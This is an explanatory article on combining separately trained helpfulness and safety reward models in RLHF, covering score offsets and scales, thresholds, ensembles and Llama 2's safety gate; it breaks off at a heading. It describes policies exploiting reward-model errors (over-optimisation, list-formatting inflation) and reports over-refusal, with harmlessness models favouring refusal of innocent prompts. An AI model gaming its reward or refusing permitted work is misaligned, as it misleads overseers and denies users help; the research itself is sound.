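# Safety thresholds and weighted sums built from separately trained reward models

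## What do separately trained reward models leave undetermined?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, and it is trained to match human or AI judgements. Developers of language models use these scores as a training signal, and many train against several at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. They combine the two scores by adding them with weights or by setting a threshold that the safety score has to clear. A threshold at zero makes sense only if zero corresponds to something real, such as the border between safe and unsafe responses. A weighted sum requires knowing how many points of helpfulness should make up for the loss of one point of safety. However, most reward models are trained on comparisons in which a person picked the better of two responses, and comparisons provide less information about where zero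 lies and how the two scales relate than the scores appear to contain.

### Why developers train two models

A user sends a prompt, x, and a language model returns a response, y. The model being trained is called the policy, π, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes those probabilities. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the policy so that its responses score higher.

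The approach came from work on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which they preferred, because in some domains people found this easier than giving a score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. When a user asks for something harmful, the helpful response and the harmless one differ, so the team had labelers put helpfulness first in the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

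With two reward models, developers can ask annotators about one quality at a time and decide afterwards how to balance the qualities. Meta trained two for Llama 2, and the Safe RLHF method pairs a reward model with a cost model that gives more harmful responses higher scores. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) applied a safety reward to harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward to harmless ones.

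*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also found this conflict: across its training configurations for AI agents, gains in safety came with proportional losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once only moved the agent along the same trade-off line. Good compromises were still possible, since an agent that gathered information and then offered the user clear options, without acting, usually scored perfectly on safety and high on helpfulness.

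In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models from six small language models, using helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. The models trained on only one kind of comparison were very one-sided. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with innocent ones that only sound dangerous, the harmlessness models correctly favoured refusal in 99% of the dangerous cases but correctly favoured an answer in only 6% of the innocent ones. The corresponding figures were 12% and 91% for the helpfulness models, and 86% and 64% for the models trained on both. So if a developer trains separate helpfulness and harmlessness models, nearly all of the judgement about when to refuse depends on the rule that combines them.

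Mixing also reduced accuracy. With a 135-million-parameter base model, the specialised models correctly predicted 70% and 71% of held-out comparisons of their own kind, while the mixed model predicted 64% of the combined set. At 1.7 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, the figures were 75%, 74% and 73%, so the gap had almost closed. Tanwar and Atanasova trace the loss to neurons that both objectives use. When they switched these neurons off in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. When they replaced the neurons' activations with those from a helpful or a harmless model, the two replacements tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks but showed no clear pattern on helpfulness tasks. This is fair evidence of interference in small models. For large ones, control over the balance looks like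 the better reason to keep the scores separate.

### The zero that comparisons cannot fix

Developers turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, y) is the score. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo rating in chess, where the gap between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. The assumption is a simplification: as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, it has no room for ties, or for people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To fit the model, developers minimise the average over the data of

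loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that the annotator chose and y_l the one that the annotator rejected.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same preference probability (73%) and the same loss (0.31) as scores of 102 and 101. Statisticians have long known this; *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Ford's 1957 work with the theory of what the data identify. The usual remedy is to set the overall level of the scores by convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all items to add up to zero.

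A single convention of that sort is enough for a chess league, where results link every player to every other. It is not enough for a language model, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt and never a response to one prompt with a response to another. Each prompt is an island. For any function b(x) of the prompt, the scores

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x)

fit every comparison as well as r does, as both Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out. The function b(x) is the per-prompt offset. Two responses to a question about baking may score 2 and 1 while two responses to a question about explosives score 102 and 101, and the comparisons contain nothing to contradict this, or to contradict −50 and −51.

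The zero point of a reward model's scores depends on its architecture and on how its parameters are initialised and trained. A reward model is typically a language model with a linear layer on top, so the score is w·h(x, y) + c, where h is the model's internal representation of the text, w is a list of learned weights and c is the layer's constant bias. Training on comparisons uses only the difference between two scores, Δ, in which c cancels. The gradient of the loss with respect to c is therefore −(1 − σ(Δ)) × (1 − 1) = 0, and the comparisons never change c. It stays at its random starting value unless the optimiser also shrinks all parameters towards zero, and neither the starting value nor the shrinkage has anything to do with safety. The part of the zero point that varies with the prompt shifts during training, but only as a side effect of changes to weights that serve other purposes.

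Developers set the zero by hand, usually to keep training stable. Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards to a mean of zero, noting that the learning problem leaves their position "underdetermined". Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written by labelers averaged zero. Each method shifts all of a model's scores by one constant, which leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the minimum or median score across several reward models, which is meaningless if every model has its own b(x). They therefore added a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², which draws the two scores of each pair towards opposite sides of zero. This determines b(x), but zero then means roughly "midway between the two responses that were compared", so if both were dangerous, the less dangerous one gets a positive score.

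### The unit that annotators fix

The logistic form does, however, fix the scale, or unit, of the scores. Ouyang and colleagues state that the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a human labeler will prefer one response to the other, so a gap of one point stands for a 73% preference in every Bradley-Terry reward model. If annotators split 73 to 27, doubling the gap from one point to two raises the expected loss from 0.58 to 0.66.

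So the unit reflects how consistently people chose. If 90% of annotators prefer one of two responses for its helpfulness, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points. If 75% prefer one response in another pair for its safety, the gap is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1 points. If the two scores are added with equal weights, the safety difference counts half as much as the helpfulness difference, because the annotators disagreed more about it. The calculation doesn't include the size of the harm. Annotators might split 99 to 1 between a polite reply and a rude one, which gives a gap of 4.6 points. They might split only 60 to 40 between two sets of instructions for handling a chemical, one of which would injure the reader, because few of them know any chemistry, and that gives a gap of 0.4 points.

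In a standard derivation of the model, each response has a value u, which annotators perceive with random error of spread s. With a suitable distribution for the errors, the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ((u₁ − u₂)/s). The fitted gap is therefore the difference in value divided by s, and comparisons alone can't determine the two separately. The spread can also vary within one data set. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens using a single Bradley-Terry scale for easy and hard domains to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker, and suggests a learned variance term as a possible fix.

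Reward models trained on different groups of labelers can score in different units. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that labelers from a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. If all pairs of responses were equally hard and the two groups judged comparable material, though neither is likely to hold exactly, then 84% of the first group and 87% of the second would have favoured the better response. Those percentages correspond to gaps of 1.6 and 1.9 points between the two responses' scores, so a reward model trained on the second group's labels would give scores about a sixth larger for the same responses.

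In practice, the gaps also depart from pure log-odds. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make errors even when the difference is extreme. Under that assumption, the 90% and 75% preferences above become gaps of 2.8 and 1.25 points, and the safety gap is 44% of the helpfulness gap instead of half. Training also affects the gaps. According to *When Distance Distracts* (2025), Bradley-Terry training makes only weak updates on pairs close together in the model's internal representation, even when the model ranks them wrongly. Correcting for this raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by more than 5% on average. A reward model that predicts its annotators poorly will also tend to produce small gaps. That may be why Tanwar and Atanasova found that their mixed models' scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised ones, even on items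 that the mixed models got right.

Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, call the scale of a comparison-trained reward model arbitrary. Because reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards, they rescale the model's rewards every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by experiment. The fit does determine a unit, so "arbitrary" is too strong for the scale itself, but it fairly describes the relation between that unit and anything a developer cares about.

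### Labels on single responses

Annotators can also judge one response at a time, as safe or unsafe, or as correct or incorrect. If developers train on such labels with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the score becomes the log-odds that the response is good, as Wang and colleagues set out:

r(x, y) = log [P(good | x, y) / (1 − P(good | x, y))].

With single-response labels, adding a constant to every score changes the loss. If the scores are again 2 and 1, and the annotator labels the first response safe and the second unsafe, the two losses add up to 1.4. If the scores are 102 and 101, the losses add up to 101, nearly all of it from the unsafe response, which the model rates as almost certainly safe. Every example contributes a gradient to the final layer's bias, and at the best fit the average predicted probability of "safe" matches the share of safe labels. Zero is the score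 at which an annotator is as likely to answer "safe" as "unsafe". This is why Eisenstein and colleagues could combine reward models trained on single-response labels without any adjustment.

The scores are still log-odds, though. A score of −3 means that about 95% of annotators would call the response unsafe, whether it contains a slur or a recipe for poison. Developers can avoid log-odds by defining the scale in advance. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores safety from 0 to 1 by how closely a response follows a written content policy, and also scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. A response with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is.

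### What the policy does with a score

A policy can reach high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model, so in the last step of RLHF developers usually hold it near its starting point, the base policy π₀. They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over the policy's own responses, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has a simple form:

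π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line. For each prompt the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies coincide. Actual training gets only part of the way to this optimum.

The exponential makes the policy sensitive to score gaps. Wang and colleagues compare two responses, which people would prefer to a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10, although a reader might hardly notice the difference between them.

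Adding b(x) to the score of every response to the prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β), so the policy does not change. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, which developers tune by trial and error anyway. With a single reward model, they can therefore ignore the scores' zero point and account for their unit by tuning β.

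## Which ways of combining scores depend on the unknown offsets and scales?

When developers use two or more reward models, the rule that turns the scores into a single reward determines whether the zeros and units still matter. A simple way to check a rule is to replace each score r_i(x, y) by

a_i r_i(x, y) + b_i(x)

and see whether the trained policy changes. Here a_i is a positive number that changes the scale of model i, and b_i(x) is its per-prompt offset. Comparisons leave b_i(x) undetermined, and the unit that they do fix has little to do with how much safety should count.

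Suppose two responses to the same prompt have these scores: response A gets 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response B gets 2 for both. The scores could then change in one of two ways. The first adds 5 to every safety score for this prompt. The second doubles every helpfulness score, as would happen if the helpfulness annotators had made errors half as large.

### Weighted sums

Putting the changed scores into a weighted sum gives

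Σ w_i (a_i r_i + b_i(x)) = Σ (w_i a_i) r_i + Σ w_i b_i(x).

The last term doesn't contain y. The offsets of any number of models combine into one constant per prompt, which cancels in the optimal policy. It also cancels, on average, in training that stops short of the optimum. A policy's probabilities for a prompt add up to one, so the constant adds the same amount to the expected reward whatever the policy is, and its gradient is zero. The offsets also don't affect best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest score.

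The scales do not cancel, so model i's effective weight in the sum is w_i a_i rather than the w_i the developer chose. In the example, A and B tie at 4 points each with equal weights, and adding 5 to the safety scores leaves them tied at 9. Doubling the helpfulness scores instead puts A ahead by 7 to 6. If β = 1 and the base policy gives both responses the same probability, the optimal policy then produces A about 2.7 times as often as B.

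This dependence on scale is much easier to correct for than a dependence on offsets would be. Each model has only one scale, so a developer can correct for the scales without knowing them by trying several weights and keeping the one that gives the best behaviour. But each model has a separate unknown offset for every prompt, including prompts nobody has written yet, so tuning a few weights can't correct for the offsets. Retraining a model invalidates the correction for scale. If a new helpfulness model gives scores a sixth larger because its annotators agreed more, the same weights give helpfulness a sixth more influence.

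The offsets cancel only among responses to the same prompt. Some developers also use reward models to select responses across prompts, for instance when filtering training data, and a mediocre response can then outscore a good one because its prompt has a higher offset. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for this purpose, includes methods that subtract all or part of each prompt's mean score. One method subtracts the overall mean plus a fraction of the difference between the prompt's mean and the overall mean. The fraction approaches 1 when prompt means differ by much more than sampling noise would explain. Partial subtraction makes sense because some prompts do get better responses than others, and full subtraction would erase that difference along with the offsets.

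Weighted sums are robust, but they let a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Wang and colleagues compare two responses by how often people would prefer each one to a reference response. People would prefer one 90% of the time on each of two qualities, and the other 45% of the time on the first quality and 99% on the second. The log-odds add up to 4.4 in both cases, so the sum treats the two responses as equally good. If the first quality is safety, many developers would want a rule that distinguishes between them.

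### Minimums, products and thresholds

Unfortunately, no other continuous function of the scores shares the weighted sum's immunity to offsets. Let f be the function that turns a response's list of scores r into a reward. The offsets b cancel in the optimal policy only if they raise the reward of every response to the prompt by the same amount, so f(r + b) − f(r) can't depend on r. Setting r to zero shows that this amount must be f(b) − f(0), and therefore

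f(r + b) − f(0) = [f(r) − f(0)] + [f(b) − f(0)].

The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums plus a constant. Wang and colleagues note that, for a single reward model, any non-linear transformation of the score is sensitive to the offset. For best-of-n sampling, only the order of the responses matters, so an increasing function of a weighted sum also works. The argument covers rules that use only the scores of the response being evaluated. A rule that can also use the scores of other responses to the same prompt can avoid this restriction by first subtracting their average.

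Taking the minimum of the two scores is the obvious way to prevent helpfulness from making up for harm. In the original example, this picks B, whose lower score is 2 against 1 for A. With 5 added to the safety scores, A's lower score is 3 and B's is still 2, so the minimum picks A. The safety model ranks the two responses exactly as before, but its scores are now so high that both minimums are helpfulness scores. Adding the same offset to both models' scores would not change the choice, because it would raise both minimums equally. The choice depends on the difference between the two models' offsets, which comparisons also leave undetermined.

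Multiplying the scores gives

(r₁ + b₁)(r₂ + b₂) = r₁r₂ + b₂r₁ + b₁r₂ + b₁b₂,

so each model's offset becomes a weight on the other model's score. The original products are 3 for A and 4 for B. With 5 added to safety they are 18 and 14. Rescaling is harmless here, since it multiplies every product by the same number and has the same effect as changing β. But if both scores can be negative, a response that is bad in both respects gets a positive reward, so the product needs a meaningful zero more than most rules do.

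A fixed threshold has the same weakness. Suppose a developer rejects every response with a safety score below 1.5 and then picks the most helpful of the rest. A fails the threshold, so B wins. With the added 5 points, both pass and A wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that safety gating needs an additional layer that converts reward scores into calibrated probabilities. That layer would have to take the prompt into account. A formula that uses only the score would not fix the problem, because it would assign the same probability to a score of 2 on a baking question and a score of 2 on an explosives question.

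Other rules switch between models. A developer might use the safety score for responses below the threshold and the helpfulness score for the others, and Meta's safety gate for Llama 2 is a rule of this general kind. If two responses to one prompt fall on different sides, the difference between their rewards is

(r₁(x, y₁) + b₁(x)) − (r₂(x, y₂) + b₂(x)),

and b₁(x) − b₂(x) doesn't go away. Switching by prompt is safe from this. If all responses to a harmful prompt get the safety score and all responses to a harmless one get the helpfulness score, each prompt has a single offset, which cancels. The scales then determine how hard training pushes on each kind of prompt.

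### A constraint with a learned multiplier

Developers can also impose safety as a limit instead of including it in the reward. Let c(x, y) be the score of a cost model, which is higher for more harmful responses. Developers then maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below zero. Safe RLHF uses a constraint of this type. In training, the reward is r − λc, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above zero and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average cost is below zero.

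With the cost changed to a·c + b(x), the constraint E[a·c + b(x)] ≤ 0 becomes

E[c] ≤ −E[b(x)]/a.

If the offset b(x) is zero, the scale a cancels, and the constraint allows the same policies in any unit. If b(x) is not zero on average, it shifts the limit.

If the cost in the example is the safety score with its sign reversed, A costs −1 and B costs −2. Both are under the limit, so the best policy, ignoring the KL term, always chooses A, the more helpful response. Subtracting 1.5 from both safety scores changes the costs to 0.5 and −0.5, and the policy can then choose A at most half of the time. Doubling these costs to 1 and −1 leaves that maximum unchanged but changes the multiplier λ. A is one point more helpful than B, and λ must exactly offset that advantage, so it falls from 1 to ½ when the costs double.

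With a fixed λ, the reward r − λc is a weighted sum, so the cost offset cancels and the cost scale matters. If the algorithm adjusts λ during training, the offset matters and the scale doesn't, because the adjustment depends on whether the average cost is above or below zero. Two training runs with the same reward formula can therefore rely on different assumptions about the cost model.

The table below compares the rules. It includes an average with a penalty for disagreement, which some developers use when they have several models that score the same quality. The last three columns give the response each rule favours in the example.

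| Rule | Effect of offsets | Effect of scales | Original scores | Safety + 5 | Helpfulness × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | None | Change the effective weights | Tie | Tie | A |
| Minimum | Change the choice | Change the choice | B | A | B |
| Median of three or more scores | Change the choice | Change the choice | – | – | – |
| Average minus half the variance | Change the choice | Change the choice | B | A | B |
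| Product | Change the choice | Same as changing β | B | A | B |
| Reject if safety is below 1.5, then take the most helpful | Safety offset changes the choice | Safety scale changes the choice, unless the threshold is 0 | B | A | B |
| Safety score if it is below 1.5, otherwise helpfulness score | Change the choice | Change the choice | B | A | B |
| One model per prompt (here helpfulness) | None | Same as changing β for that prompt | A | A | A |
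| Average cost at most 0, learned multiplier | Cost offset moves the limit | Cost scale has no effect | A | A | A |

In the last column, the minimum still favours B because each response's lower score is its safety score, so raising the helpfulness scores does not affect the minimum. Changing the safety scale can reverse the choice. Multiplying the safety scores by 4 would raise A's minimum to 3 and leave B's at 2.

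### Ensembles of reward models

Most of the discussion of this problem concerns ensembles, groups of reward models trained to measure the same quality. Researchers hope that different models make different errors, so that a policy can't exploit all of them at once. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus λ times the variance among the five, where λ is here a fixed coefficient. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate annotators' disagreements.

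With mislabelled data and best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, using the average eventually led to over-optimisation, where the average kept rising while the larger model's score fell. Using the minimum or the variance penalty avoided this. All three methods improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with mislabelled ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2 and performed notably worse as a result.

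The formulas in Coste and colleagues' paper apply the minimum and the variance directly to the members' scores, with no term for per-prompt offsets. If the members' offsets for a prompt differ by more than their disagreements about the responses, the minimum always comes from the member with the lowest offset. The policy then trains on that member alone, and the ensemble performs about as well as a single model. Coste and colleagues' minimum did better than a single model, so the offsets in their ensemble were probably small compared with the disagreements. Small offsets are plausible for five copies of one pretrained model trained on the same data, but much less so for a helpfulness model and a safety model.

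The median fails in a similar way. If three models give response C scores of 1, 2 and 2, and response D scores of 2, 1 and 0, the medians are 2 and 1, so C wins. If we add 10 to the second model's scores and subtract 10 from the third's, the medians become 1 and 2, both from the first model. D now wins, even though the other two models still score C higher. C's average is two thirds of a point higher than D's in both cases.

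Eisenstein and colleagues, who stated this problem for the median and minimum in 2023, designed their penalty on each pair's scores to solve it. They add

η E[(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²]

to the loss, where η is a small positive number. If a prompt has one training pair with a score gap Δ, the penalty is zero when the scores are Δ/2 and −Δ/2. The model can reach that point without changing Δ, so the penalty costs nothing in accuracy and even a tiny η is enough to fix the offset. If a prompt has several pairs, the offset that minimises the penalty is the one that makes the average score of all the responses in those pairs zero.

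The penalty places zero at the average response in the training pairs. This works for models trained on the same pairs, as Eisenstein and colleagues' were, but not for models trained on different ones. Suppose three responses to a prompt have true values of 4, 2 and 0. One model trains on the first two responses and places its zero at 3. Another trains on the last two and places its zero at 1. If both measure the differences perfectly, the first scores the three responses 1, −1 and −3, and the second scores them 3, 1 and −1. The models agree on the differences between responses, but the first scores every response 2 points lower, so taking the minimum of the two scores would always select the first model's. Helpfulness and safety data usually contain different pairs and often different prompts. For a prompt in neither data set, the penalty works only as far as the models generalise this placement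 of zero.

Even with the penalty in place, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score worked worse overall than the alternatives, while taking the average was usually the best or close to it. On a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with the average of five reward models beat the starting policy 90% of the time when the models differed from pretraining onwards, and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning. With a single model, the figure was 85.3%. On this task, more conservative rules did slightly better than the average only when the reward models were smaller. These results come from human preference data, unlike those of Coste and colleagues, and they suggest that a developer who averages to avoid the offset problem loses little performance. But no rule helps when the models share an error. Several models in the helpfulness ensemble rewarded lists, and the share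 of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% after training.

### What later ensemble work does about offsets

The invariance is now textbook material, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it as a numbered proposition. Ensemble methods account for it less consistently. Those that average are safe even if they weren't designed with it in mind. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an average converges on the true reward as the ensemble grows, provided that the members are right on average. Some developers average the models' parameters instead of their scores, which *UMM-RM* (2025) lists among the main lines of work. This produces one reward model with one offset per prompt, which cancels.

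More pessimistic methods have more to lose. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the average, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula for the combined reward of K members:

−β log [(1/K) Σ exp(−r_i/β)].

As β grows, this approaches the average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the minimum. If the members' scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues do not discuss per-prompt offsets, but in their formula, adding b_i(x) to a member's scores multiplies its term in the sum by exp(−b_i(x)/β). Offsets therefore matter more when β is small and the rule is more pessimistic. With β = 10, a member whose offset is one point lower than the others' gets about 11% more weight. With β = 0.1, it gets about 22,000 times as much weight.

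The variance penalty depends on them in a less obvious way. With offsets, the variance among the members is

Var(r_i) + 2 Cov(r_i, b_i) + Var(b_i).

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels, but the covariance varies between responses. It is larger for responses that members with high offsets score highly, so the rule penalises those responses more. In the running example, the added 5 points give the safety model a high offset, and the penalty falls mostly on B, the safer response.

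Several papers standardise each model's scores before combining them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) normalises its reward to zero mean and unit variance under the reference policy before working out worst cases. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), on filling in missing parts of images, identifies inconsistent reward distributions as a core difficulty and reformulates its ensemble as a calibrated reward. It also finds that the choice of weights significantly affects performance. Using a single mean and standard deviation for each model can make the scales more alike and remove an offset that is the same for every prompt, but it can't remove one that varies from prompt to prompt.

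In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) put all judges on a common scale by subtracting each judge's mean and dividing by a scale factor, but their equations still include a separate offset for each judge and prompt. They show that, with fixed weights, these offsets cancel when a system chooses among responses to one prompt. But the offsets inflate the measured disagreement. Two judges that agree on every comparison but have offsets of 0 and 4 show a variance of 4 on every response, so a developer who treats disagreement as a warning sign would get a false alarm each time. Afrin and Shihab remove the offsets from their error estimates by taking the difference between two responses to the same prompt. They also cite a 2026 audit by Landesberg of 5,000 prompts, in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels badly overstated its value for choosing among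 four responses, because differences between prompts accounted for most of the agreement.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) corrects the offsets separately for each prompt. Its method, PEPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) as the score. PEPO splits the data into disjoint parts and trains one policy on each. Before taking the minimum of the policies' scores, it subtracts from each score that policy's average score on responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. Zero again corresponds to the average response in the data, but the correction no longer depends on how well a penalty generalises.

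It does require other responses to the same prompt, and a new user's prompt has none. The data set in Barla and colleagues' large experiments has one pair of responses per prompt, so even for a training prompt, the member trained on that pair has no responses to use from the other parts of the data. Those experiments use a faster version of PEPO that leaves out the correction and takes the minimum over the members' probabilities for each successive token (a word or part of a word). Even so, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its responses beat the starting model's responses 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation.

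This success is weak evidence that offsets are harmless in general, because DPO scores are more constrained than those of an ordinary reward model. Each member's probabilities must sum to one, so the average of exp(score/β) over the base policy's responses equals one for every prompt. All the members share the same base policy, so their zero points are set relative to the same responses even without the correction.

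## What did the safety threshold in Llama 2 mean?

Meta's Llama 2 chat models are a well-documented case of a threshold on a learned safety score. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety gate that switches between the scores of the helpfulness and safety reward models, so the result depends on the models' offsets. Meta's later reports describe other methods, but the 2023 paper gives enough detail to work out what the threshold meant and where it could fail.

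### How the gate worked

Each reward model produces log-odds, which a sigmoid turns into a score between 0 and 1. Let R_s be the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score. Meta had tagged the training prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The combined score was

R_c = R_s if the prompt is tagged or R_s < 0.15,

R_c = R_h otherwise.

Touvron and colleagues then applied the logit, log[R_c/(1 − R_c)], which undoes the sigmoid, and whitened the results, which usually means subtracting the mean of a batch of scores and dividing by their standard deviation. They then subtracted a KL penalty, with β = 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. They describe this rule for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm they added late in the process. In the earlier rounds they used only rejection sampling, in which the policy trains on the highest-scoring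 of several responses.

The paper gives both scores for several responses to a user who wants "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The responses come from versions of the model trained on different amounts of safety data. The last two columns below show the result of applying the rule to each response, before whitening.

| Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward if the prompt is tagged | Reward if it is not |
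|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of insults | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Second set of insults | 0.18 | 0.66 | −1.52 | 0.66 |
| Refusal with a few mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 2.31 | −0.08 |
| Plain refusal | 0.93 | 0.38 | 2.59 | −0.49 |

The plain refusal gets the highest reward if the prompt is tagged. Otherwise, the second set of insults does, because its safety score is just above the threshold. The two sets of insults are much alike, but their rewards differ by 3.6 points. If every safety logit were 0.22 lower, the second set would also fall below the threshold, its reward would drop from 0.66 to −1.74, and the refusal with mild jokes would get the highest reward.

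### How much the threshold caught

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. That is, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low.

The paper also reports that in 18% of the safety comparisons the preferred response was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. That makes 44% of all responses unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, then out of every 100 responses the threshold flagged 24 unsafe ones and 3 safe ones. The other 73 included 20 unsafe ones.

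However, these figures come from prompts that annotators wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour, and Meta would tag those prompts. The threshold does nothing on a tagged prompt, since the response gets its safety score either way. It matters only on untagged prompts, for which Touvron and colleagues report no precision or recall. Suppose one in a hundred responses to untagged prompts is unsafe, and the threshold catches the same 55% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones. Then only about 9% of the responses it catches are unsafe. The real figure was probably higher, because a safe answer about baking is easier to recognise than a safe answer about explosives, but the 0.89 is little help in estimating it.

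A threshold of 0.15 is lenient. If the safety score is the probability that a response is safe, this threshold suits a developer who thinks that treating a safe response as unsafe is 5.7 times as bad as missing an unsafe one (0.85/0.15). Meta could be somewhat lenient because the tags already covered the prompts it considered risky. The helpfulness model also gave some protection, since its training data included safety comparisons. It predicted 62.8% of the comparisons in the safety test set correctly, against 64.5% for the safety model. Where annotators had called one response significantly better, the figures were 89.9% and 94.3%. Meta's helpfulness model was therefore much less one-sided than the small ones that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on helpfulness data alone.

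It still made serious mistakes. One response in the paper explains how to set up a Ponzi scheme, and it has a safety score of 0.21 and a helpfulness score of 0.98. Its reward would be −1.32 on a tagged prompt, but on an untagged prompt it would pass the threshold and get 3.89.

### Where each model's zero came from

Comparisons alone can't fix the zero of the safety score, but Touvron and colleagues at Meta also used an auxiliary safety loss. With this loss, the share of unsafe responses that the model caught at a threshold of 0.5 (a raw score of zero) rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Average accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so most of the gain in recall probably came from moving scores relative to zero, not from ranking responses better.

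The paper gives no formula for this loss in either its description of reward-model training or its appendix on the loss. The obvious candidate is a yes-or-no loss on single responses, since Meta's annotators recorded which responses in each safety comparison were safe. If Meta used such a loss, a safety score of 0.15 meant roughly a 15% chance that an annotator would call the response safe. The test results fit this reading. If scores below 0.15 are accurate probabilities, at least 85% of those responses should be unsafe, and 89% were.

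The rise in recall is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting a constant from every safety score would raise recall too, but it would also catch more safe responses. The ablation results don't include how many safe responses scored below 0.5. If the recall figures of 90.4% and 55% come from the same model, raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.5 would have caught another 35% of the unsafe responses. Meta presumably decided that it would also have caught too many safe ones.

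Even without the auxiliary loss, 73% of unsafe responses scored below zero, so zero already worked as a rough threshold. The pairs in which both responses were unsafe suggest why it was not good enough. Training on a comparison raises the score of the less dangerous response and lowers the other, but it does not push both scores below zero, as training on a safety label for each response does.

For helpfulness, annotators chose the better response and recorded how strongly they preferred it, but the paper describes no label for whether a response was helpful enough in itself. A helpfulness score of 0.5 or 0.15 therefore has no fixed meaning. Meta started both the helpfulness and safety reward models from its pretrained chat models and gave each some of the other's training data, which may have kept their zero points fairly close. But these similarities constrain the zero points only weakly,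 and Meta trained new reward models as weekly batches of annotations arrived, so each new helpfulness model could have a different zero point.

### How an offset reverses the order

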